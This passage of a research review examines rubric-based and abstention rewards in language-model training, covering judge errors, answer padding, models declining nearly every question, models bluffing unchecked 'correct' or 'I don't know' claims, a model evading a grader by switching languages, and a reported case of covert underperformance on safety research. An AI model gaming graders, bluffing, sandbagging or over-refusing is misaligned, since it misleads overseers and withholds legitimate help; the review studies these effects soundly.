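In another version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

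The model that writes the rubric also adds requirements that aren't in the reference answer. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and asks for reasons and examples. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. Under the weights above, that sentence would earn 36% of the reward on its own rubric. The low score is fair here because the reference answer leaves out the reasons and examples.

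### A correct answer with a low score

Suppose the question is "Why does ice float?" and a response reads: "Water molecules settle further apart when they freeze, so ice is less dense than liquid water. An object floats if it is less dense than the liquid around it." That is a complete answer. A longer response adds several facts but also claims that ice floats because of trapped air. An invented rubric might score them like this:

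| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct | Long, with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says ice is less dense than liquid water | 1.0 | met | met |
| Essential: says the molecules are further apart in ice | 1.0 | met | met |
| Important: gives both densities | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Important: names Archimedes' principle | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Optional: gives an everyday example | 0.3 | not met | met |
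| Optional: explains why lakes freeze from the top | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Pitfall: avoids the claim that trapped air makes ice float | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2.9 / 4.9 = 0.59 | 4.0 / 4.9 = 0.82 |

The long response scores higher despite its error, and without the error it would score 1. The short response's 0.59 is close to what the real weights in the medical rubrics of *Rubrics as Rewards* would give. Essential criteria and pitfalls together make up about 58% of the weight in those rubrics, so a response that got all of those right and nothing else would typically receive a little over half the reward.

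Partial credit also protects the short response less than it seems to, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. If a group contains four short answers scoring 0.59 and four long ones scoring 1, the short ones get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. The advantages would be the same if the short answers scored 0.99.

A criterion that rewards brevity could offset this, but the instructions for writing rubrics suggest making it optional. With a weight of 0.3, it would raise the short answer's score to 0.62 and lower the score of the long answer with the error to 0.77, so the long answer would still score higher.

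The same instructions can penalise an unusual order. If the reasoning should come before the answer, they require the model to include an important criterion for that order. A response that states its conclusion before justifying it would fail that criterion, even if its content were identical.

### Judge errors and criterion errors

A good response can lose marks because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criterion itself is too narrow. If a judge overlooked the mention of molecular spacing in the short answer about ice, that would be a judge error. Requiring the name of Archimedes' principle is a criterion error, and even a perfect judge would withhold the marks. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only judge errors.

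An example from *Rubrics as Rewards* comes close to a criterion error. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The calculation uses the patient's weight and a measurement called the base deficit. One important criterion also requires the explanation to include three other blood values from the question. An answer that gives the right dose for the right reasons but doesn't repeat those values would lose 13% of the reward.

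*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured judge errors by comparing several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. The table shows wrong verdicts as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
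| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. The paper reports these errors as false-positive and false-negative rates, but each pair adds up to 100% with the judge's rate of agreement, so they must be shares of all verdicts. The actual false-negative rates, meaning the share of met criteria that each judge rejected, are higher because the model that wrote the responses met only a minority of the criteria. In a related sample, it met about 29% of them by weight. If that holds here, GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly a quarter of the medical criteria that responses had met, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected about a tenth.

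Whether a short answer meets a criterion can also depend on how the judge treats content that is implied but not stated. The study counts credit for implied content as a judge error, and these errors made up about a third of the undeserved credit it found. Insisting on explicit statements is reasonable if the criterion asks for an explicit warning to a patient, but a judge that always did so would mark down an expert for leaving out an obvious step.

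Responses grew less with the stricter judge, although the points above suggest they would grow more. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and to 2.8 times with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. The weaker judge probably gave more credit for vague extra material, so padding earned more reward.

### Most of the weight is on things to include

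The same study classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that require the response to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or other undesirable content carried 8.6%. About half of the total weight was on specific statements, and much of the rest was on lists, disclaimers and style. In the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight was on containing something and 22.5% was on avoiding undesirable content.

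Rubrics probably look like this because it is easier to list the facts a good answer might contain than all the ways an answer could go wrong. But many of the listed facts may be minor. *Autorubric* (2026) describes 931 criteria that AI researchers wrote for a benchmark of 65 questions. Of these, 14% concern core findings, 51% are supporting points, and 35% are details that would be nice to have. Although core findings have the highest weight, a response that gave all of them and nothing else would score less than 25%.

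In the study of 12,956 criteria, researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, to see how such weights affect training. After training, the model's responses contained 42.5% of the "things to include" by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on things to avoid fell slightly. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Three strong models then compared responses from before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

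| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On 70% of the questions, excluding ties, the trained model's response scored higher under the rubric, but judges without a rubric preferred the original. So the longer and apparently worse response often got the higher rubric score.

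The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. The judges were told to rate concision separately and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response. Judges without those instructions might have penalised length less. The instructions less easily explain the loss of factual correctness, since longer responses contained more incorrect claims.

The results also don't prove that the rubrics' emphasis on what to include caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train a second model on more balanced rubrics. The same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on the HealthBench questions, which have more balanced rubrics, but the different questions could also explain the smaller drop.

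### How reliably do judges apply one criterion?

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts, each on whether a response met one criterion taken from the user's instructions. Four models first judged every criterion, and the researchers discarded the cases on which the models agreed. The models then took a second, closer look at the rest, and the cases on which they now agreed went into the easy set. Two other models decided the remaining cases, which went into the hard set.

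GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set with 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that decided the answers. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's answers 85% of the time in a sample, so small differences between good judges don't mean much. These scores are also a poor guide to how well models judge ordinary criteria, since the benchmark leaves out cases on which the models agreed immediately.

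Judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way on a mixed sample, compared with 63.4% when it graded all the criteria at once without explanations. The benefit may be much smaller on typical criteria. In the medical part of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, grading each criterion separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points.

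Some judges had particular trouble with criteria about the order of a response. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of them, while GPT-OSS-120B was right on 95%. The criteria were legitimate because the user had asked for that order. Pan and colleagues don't report wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, so their results can't show whether judges were too harsh on unusual arrangements.

### Attempts to measure rigid criteria

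Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list rigidity as one of nine ways a rubric can fail. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts and had a language model make some of the criteria needlessly narrow. GPT-5.5 then simulated a panel of five experts voting on whether each criterion was essential. Support for a rubric fell as the researchers made more of its criteria rigid.

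This shows that a panel can detect rigidity that researchers deliberately added, but not how common rigidity is in ordinary rubrics. Asking a model to inspect the rubric was less reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to identify which fault, if any, a rubric contained, it recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound.

The panel did find one problem in the original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 that the researchers could score, the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. A short answer that covered only the essentials would do particularly badly on such a rubric. But the experts on the panel were simulated, and real specialists might have defended the weights.

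A more direct way to test a criterion is to find a good response that fails it and see whether meeting it would improve the response. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) does this with a multiple-choice question about prime numbers, where the suspect criterion requires the response to check the options in at least two separate steps.

Testing the two-step criterion on a response that meets it gives a misleading result. The editing model breaks the criterion by removing the whole justification, so the judge prefers the original and the two steps look necessary. The second test starts from a response that justifies the answer in one step. Splitting that justification in two doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion. Running the second test on a large sample of existing rubrics could provide the missing estimate of how often criteria are too narrow.

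In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted general statements that weren't needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini then withdrew the credit in 6.9% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 5.0%. So a judge may sometimes penalise a response for being shorter even when it omits nothing the criterion requires. However, some of these verdicts might also have changed if the judge had regraded the unedited response.

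The researchers mainly wanted to test the opposite error, undeserved credit. When they deleted the required content instead, the two judges still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, so undeserved credit was a much bigger problem in this test than wrongly withheld credit.

Another idea is to write the rubric without a reference answer, so that it doesn't copy one solution. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, models trained on rubrics written without references scored 32.0% on HealthBench, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with them and 34.8% for rubrics written by humans. But HealthBench gives most of its weight to things a response should include, so it might not show any benefit for short or unusual answers.

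### Rubrics that change during training

Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to stop judges from giving credit for missing content. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The method can also cut the reward by up to half if a response is padded, irrelevant or incoherent.

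The rubric also changes between stages of training. A language model rewrites ambiguous criteria after seeing the policy's responses. The method keeps a revision only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges. This could correct a judge that misunderstands an unusual answer, but it doesn't remove requirements that were unnecessary to begin with.

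The method also raises the weight of groups of criteria that the policy often fails. This is sensible when the policy is making mistakes, but if good responses fail a criterion because it is too narrow, the added weight could increase the pressure to conform. Limits on the weights do prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

Across three small models, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. Its lead over the best of three other training algorithms was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per setting. These results don't measure whether the method treats unusual answers more fairly.

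### Weighting criteria like exam questions

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead change how the verdicts combine into a reward. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, comes from statistical models of exams. It treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that a response of quality z meets the criterion is

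P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and criterion. The reward is the quality z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

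One small Qwen model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this method than with ordinary GRPO. Two other models did about equally well with either method. Responses were shorter on average in every comparison, by 11% to 48% depending on the model. So the method can reduce padding without making responses meet fewer criteria, at least on these tasks.

It could also reduce the influence of an unnecessary criterion if the verdicts on it were mostly unrelated to those on the other criteria. But verdicts on unnecessary criteria may well be correlated with each other. Long answers about ice would tend to include the densities, Archimedes' principle and the frozen lake, while short ones would include none of them. The model could then treat coverage as quality and count all three as strong evidence of a good answer.

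Yazdani and colleagues found that a single underlying quality explained most of the statistical dependence between verdicts, but this doesn't show what that quality is. Their model also assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion, and meeting one more always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same. The complete long answer about ice would therefore still score higher than the short one, whatever values of a and b the network predicted.

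Both methods can change how much a criterion counts, but neither would credit a merit that no criterion covers. Writing down several acceptable approaches in advance can widen the list of criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, recommends separate paths for alternative solutions. It also recommends judging the steps after an early mistake against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that one error doesn't invalidate everything after it.

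Separate paths help only with alternatives that the rubric's author thought of. The version of *Rubrics as Rewards* in which the judge gives one overall score leaves more room for unexpected answers, because the judge doesn't have to add up fixed points. But the judge is still instructed to base the score on how well the response satisfies the rubric, and the study doesn't test whether good answers that the rubric missed actually score higher this way.

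## What happens when the correct response is to decline?

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a model gains nothing by saying "I don't know", so training mostly removes that response. But in several experiments from 2026, a modest reward for declining led small models to decline almost every question, including ones they could answer.

### Three reasons to decline

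Some questions can't be answered from the information given. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives the example of a contest problem about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. Given this version, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The correct response is that the problem doesn't give enough information, so scoring that response 0 would be a false negative.

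Other questions have an answer that the model doesn't know. Saying "I don't know" is then honest but unhelpful, and how much reward it should get depends on what the designer wants.

Finally, a model should sometimes refuse a request it could fulfill, such as a request for help with a crime. The model's confidence in its answer is irrelevant here, so the arithmetic below doesn't apply.

### When does a guess pay?

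When only correct answers earn a reward, guessing never does worse than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined score this way, giving no credit for "I don't know".

A penalty of L for wrong answers changes this. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. Declining still earns 0, so answering pays only if

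p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the question, as some human exams do. (Its own example pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

A designer can get the same effect by rewarding "I don't know" instead of penalising mistakes. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *a* for declining, then answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above *a*.

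False negatives raise the confidence threshold for answering. If the answer checker randomly rejects a share f of correct answers, answering beats declining only if p(1 − f) is above L/(1 + L). Huang and colleagues reported an average f of 14% for one common checker. At that rate, with L = 3, the model needs a confidence of 87% instead of 75%. With L = 9, it does better by declining even when it is certain, because the penalties for wrongly rejected answers outweigh the rewards for accepted ones.

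### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues trained four small open models, three Qwen and one Llama, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell. After training, the four models usually declined 2% or less of the unanswerable questions in three test sets, and never more than 16%.

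This happened without any grading errors. The standard training problems all had answers, so the designers meant for declining to score 0. The models learned to guess on answerable questions and then did the same on unanswerable ones.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table compares standard training with training on this mixture.

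| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on AMC, a school competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

The AMC set has only 40 questions. On the four larger sets of answerable problems, accuracy fell by at most 5 points.

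Shi and colleagues take the factual results as a sign that the models had learned the limits of their own knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had started to decline nearly every factual question would have scored just as well.

Accuracy on answerable problems fell further when a larger share of the questions were unanswerable. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 55% to 45%, and the Llama model's fell from 36% to 25%. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a share u of the questions are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and p is its chance of solving a question if it is answerable. Declining earns an average reward of u, while answering earns (1 − u)p. When u is 10%, declining earns more on questions where p is below 11%. When u is 50%, declining earns more wherever p is below 100%.

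The remedy creates some false negatives of its own. A language model wrote the unanswerable versions, and the researchers judged only 87% of a sample correct. Some of the others presumably still had an answer, and a policy that found it would have scored 0. The grader also accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that listed all four solutions to the blackboard problem would have scored 0 too.

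### What caution costs in correct answers

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) wanted a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. For example, if a problem says that cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, the model should point out that y is never defined. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 if a judge decided that its explanation matched a reference explanation. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

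Under this reward, admitting ignorance on a hard but answerable question costs more than guessing wrong. "I don't know" is correct only if nobody could answer the question. The researchers varied the penalty for declining answerable questions and also trained a version without any unanswerable questions (all figures are percentages):

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
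|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

With no penalty, the model declined most of the unanswerable questions but also more than a third of the answerable ones. The penalty of 1 gave a better balance. Liang and colleagues say that it preserved performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the model before training, but accuracy was 10 points lower than for the version trained without unanswerable questions. Out of every 100 answerable questions, the model trained with this penalty declined 20 more than that version did, and gave about 10 fewer correct answers and 10 fewer wrong ones.

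### How models end up declining everything

Liang and colleagues knew which training questions had no answer. When a question has an answer that the model may not know, developers often use a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with others on a set of factual questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

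| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The three-way reward prevented most wrong answers, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before training. With smaller batches, the model quickly began to decline every question, which the researchers call the "abstention trap".

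The trap comes from how GRPO compares rollouts. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. If six of eight rollouts are wrong and two decline, the refusals get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. These advantages are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The policy therefore learns to decline before it has much chance to learn the answers. Once every rollout declines, all the rewards are equal and training stops.

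KARL avoids this by changing the reward from question to question. It counts a question as one the model can answer if any rollout in the group is correct. Declining such a question earns −1, and declining any other earns +1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the ordinary 1-or-0 reward instead, so that the model learns more answers before it learns to decline.

KARL treats a model as knowing an answer if even one rollout is correct, which is a lenient test. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and KARL would then punish it for declining a question it usually gets wrong. The method also depends on an accurate grader. If the grader wrongly rejects every correct rollout in a group, KARL rewards the model for claiming not to know something it knows.

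*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more extreme collapse in agents that search Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.05, so an agent should have declined only if its chance of success was below 5%. Instead, it declined 99.9% of the time. With no reward for declining, the same model got 49% of the questions right.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the agent's starting point. When the agent first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, a reward of 0.2 for declining led it to decline only 24% of questions. An agent that already succeeds fairly often has fewer groups made up entirely of failures and refusals. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had equally unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent without the imitation stage declined 52% of test questions, and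 the agent with it declined 2%.

Zhang and colleagues did better by setting the reward for declining separately for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly. They also lowered the reward whenever the agent declined too often. With their best setting and the imitation stage, the agent declined 19% of questions, and 66% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 56%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

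Models also differ in how they respond to the same reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When declining earned 0, one model declined 78% of the time and the other 16%. When declining earned 0.3, the rates were 100% and 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these differences are too large to be chance. On open-ended mathematics, the first model never learned to decline, because it almost never declined at the start and training had hardly any refusals to reinforce.

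### Why a KL penalty may not help

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a KL penalty can fail to stop a model from drifting into constant refusal. If the policy answers with probability s, the gradients from the reward and the penalty both contain the factor s(1 − s). As s approaches 0, both gradients shrink towards 0, and almost nothing moves the model back towards answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below 0 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

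The proof requires that answering every question would lose reward on average, and that an update on one question also affects others. Ordinary language models don't meet all of the proof's conditions. But within ten training steps in the experiments, models stopped answering questions they could still solve, although one larger model later started answering again.

GRPO can also override the designer's choice of penalty. If seven of eight rollouts decline and one answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty L is 1 or 9. So once answers are rare, the effective confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

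### When training teaches a model to bluff

A grader can't check whether a model that answers "I don't know" really doesn't know. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that give credit for such unchecked claims. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and judges whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward without any check, because tests can't prove that a function is correct. The model can therefore always get a reward on a buggy function by bluffing that it is correct.

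Let b be the payment for the unchecked claim, r the payment for a successful honest attempt, and p the model's success rate when it tries. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if

pr / b > 1

The earlier threshold is a special case. Adding L to each of the rewards 1, 0 and −L gives 1 + L for a correct answer, L for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. With r = 1 + L and b = L, the condition becomes p > L/(1 + L). But p is now the model's average success rate, whereas in the earlier threshold it was the model's confidence on one question.

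Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on the code task, a logic task and school mathematics, with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. No model ended up bluffing on nearly everything when the ratio was above 1. Most did when it was below 1, but some recovered because training raised the success rate before honest attempts died out, which is the race in the title. To confirm this explanation, they also trained models with a lottery that rewarded honest claims at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine models with a real checker stayed honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

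In the mathematics experiment, the unchecked claim was "I don't know", so a model that collapsed would falsely claim ignorance. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. With a penalty of 2.93, it still answered 94% of test problems because its accuracy had improved enough during training. At four times the critical penalty, it declined at least 99% of them, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that applied the threshold to each question separately would have kept answering those problems.

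Rewarding honest attempts too much causes a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward and cutting it once the success rate has risen. This worked in three runs on the harder version of the logic task. They ran most of their other settings only once or twice, and nobody has tested the threshold on large models.

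Partial credit can also reward false claims. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. For a true statement, the right response is that no counterexample exists, but the training set contained only false statements. After imitation training, the share of 347 true theorems that the model recognised fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only successful refutations raised this to 65%. A version that also gave partial credit for failed attempts and penalised giving up reached only 34%, although it was equally good at finding real counterexamples.

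### Asking for confidence instead

A fixed penalty trains the model to use one confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that some developers therefore train a separate model for each penalty. An alternative is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, and to decide later which answers to show.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly. A model that states confidence c receives 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p. The user can then replace any answer below a chosen confidence threshold with "I don't know". Che and colleagues recommend the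 same approach because the model never stops answering during training. The reward still depends on the checker. If the checker randomly rejected 14% of correct answers, the model would learn to state 86% confidence when it is certain.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead gave declining full marks. Their grader searches a set of web pages and gives 1 to any response the pages don't contradict, including one that declines to answer. A Qwen model trained this way gave 44% fewer wrong answers on one set of factual questions and 22% fewer on another, and it mostly kept its accuracy when told to make its best guess. Under this reward alone, declining never scores lower than answering, so the researchers relied on a KL penalty to preserve correct answers. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

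### Requests that ought to be refused

A grader that checks only whether the model completed a task scores every refusal as a failure. In SWE-bench, for example, a model that declines to write a patch fails the tests whatever its reason. If a harmful request got into a training set graded this way and seven of eight rollouts carried it out, the one that refused would get an advantage of −2.65. If none of the rollouts succeeded, the refusal would not be penalized. The penalty for refusing would therefore grow as the model became more capable.

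Rewards designed for uncertainty don't solve this. A model may have high confidence that it can write working malware, so it would pass a confidence threshold and answer. KARL would be worse, because one successful rollout would count as proof that the model should have answered. The grader instead needs labels for which requests the model should refuse, just as Shi and colleagues' grader had labels for which questions had no answer. Wrong labels would then cause new false negatives, for example by giving 0 to a helpful answer to a harmless question that sounded dangerous.

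Training on ordinary tasks might also weaken refusals of harmful requests. In the hallucination tax study, training on mathematics made models less likely to decline unanswerable factual questions. But none of its eight test sets contained harmful requests, so the study doesn't show whether the effect extends to them.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that secretly did worse work on some safety research, including many tasks it arguably should have refused openly. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so the report doesn't show that punishing refusals caused this behaviour.

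## Do false negatives lower final accuracy or only slow learning?

False negatives usually slow learning. Whether they also lower final accuracy depends mostly on how long training lasts and whether the grader accepts the same answer in another form. In one set of experiments, two models finished within half a point of normal accuracy even though the grader rejected their usual format throughout training. In another, models trained with an ordinary answer checker finished nearly three points below models whose rejected answers were checked again.

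Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from results like these. Rad and colleagues expect grading errors to change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as the grader does better than chance. Egashira and colleagues report a similar result for false negatives. But Xu and colleagues find that false negatives slow learning and also lower final accuracy, and El Mansouri and colleagues find losses from random false positives and false negatives.

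### Decimal sums and a faulty grader

Egashira and colleagues chose a task that a program can check perfectly, so that they would know about every grading error. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers built one fault at a time into the grader and trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with new questions at every step. Both models started at about 20% correct and could reach about 90% with a faultless grader.

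Some of the faulty graders rejected correct answers at random. Another rejected every correct answer that used the LaTeX code for opening a displayed formula, which both models tend to write, and a third rejected correct answers without that code. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on 500 new questions after training, as measured by a faultless grader.

| Fault during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
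|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |

When the grader rejected the formula code, both models stopped writing it and then learned almost as well as usual. Qwen's final performance was similar under all these faults, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points lower when the grader required the code. The paper nevertheless describes final performance as similar under all the faults.

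OLMo's losses could still be delays. Every run stopped at 500 steps, and the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks it almost to zero by the end. A run that is behind at that point can't catch up, and its curve flattens whether or not the model had more to learn. A rough calculation with the equation from Rad and colleagues suggests that delay alone would have left OLMo at about 77% with half of its correct answers rejected, so 80.0% is no sign of a lower ceiling. (The same calculation gives 65% for Qwen, which did far better.)

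Results from a larger model, OLMo3-32B, fit this explanation. The researchers could train it for only 250 steps, and the gap between the error-free run and the delayed runs was wider.

### When the grader rejects English

The most extreme grader in the study gave 0 to every response that the language-detection program langdetect classified as English. The questions were in English, so at first the grader rejected nearly every correct answer. Training still worked, but the delay was longer because the models had to learn to avoid that classification before they could improve at arithmetic. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words into its responses, which caused langdetect to misclassify them.

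Both models could escape because the grader rewarded a few of their early responses. If a grader rejected every answer in a domain, there would be nothing to reinforce, and Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that domain could only plateau. They didn't run this experiment, although Gupta and Joshi list the plateau among the study's results. Training on other domains might still help a little, since the model uses the same weights for every question.

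A model's workaround for one grading fault can also change the effect of another. The researchers combined the ban on English with a grader that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", right or wrong. Qwen had switched to Chinese, so it rarely wrote the word, and its training was only delayed. OLMo's accuracy collapsed, presumably because its disguised English could still include "Certainly" and earn the reward.

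### An ordinary answer checker

These faults were artificial, and each followed one simple rule on every question. Xu and colleagues studied a real checker, Prime Verifier, which wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts in the run described earlier.

To measure how false negatives affect final accuracy, they trained two Qwen models on 5,000 questions for which the checker was known to reject correct answers. They then repeated the training with TinyV, a small language model that rechecked every rejected answer and could restore the reward. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

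| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So the false negatives seem to have lowered the models' accuracy mainly on the kinds of question where the checker fails.

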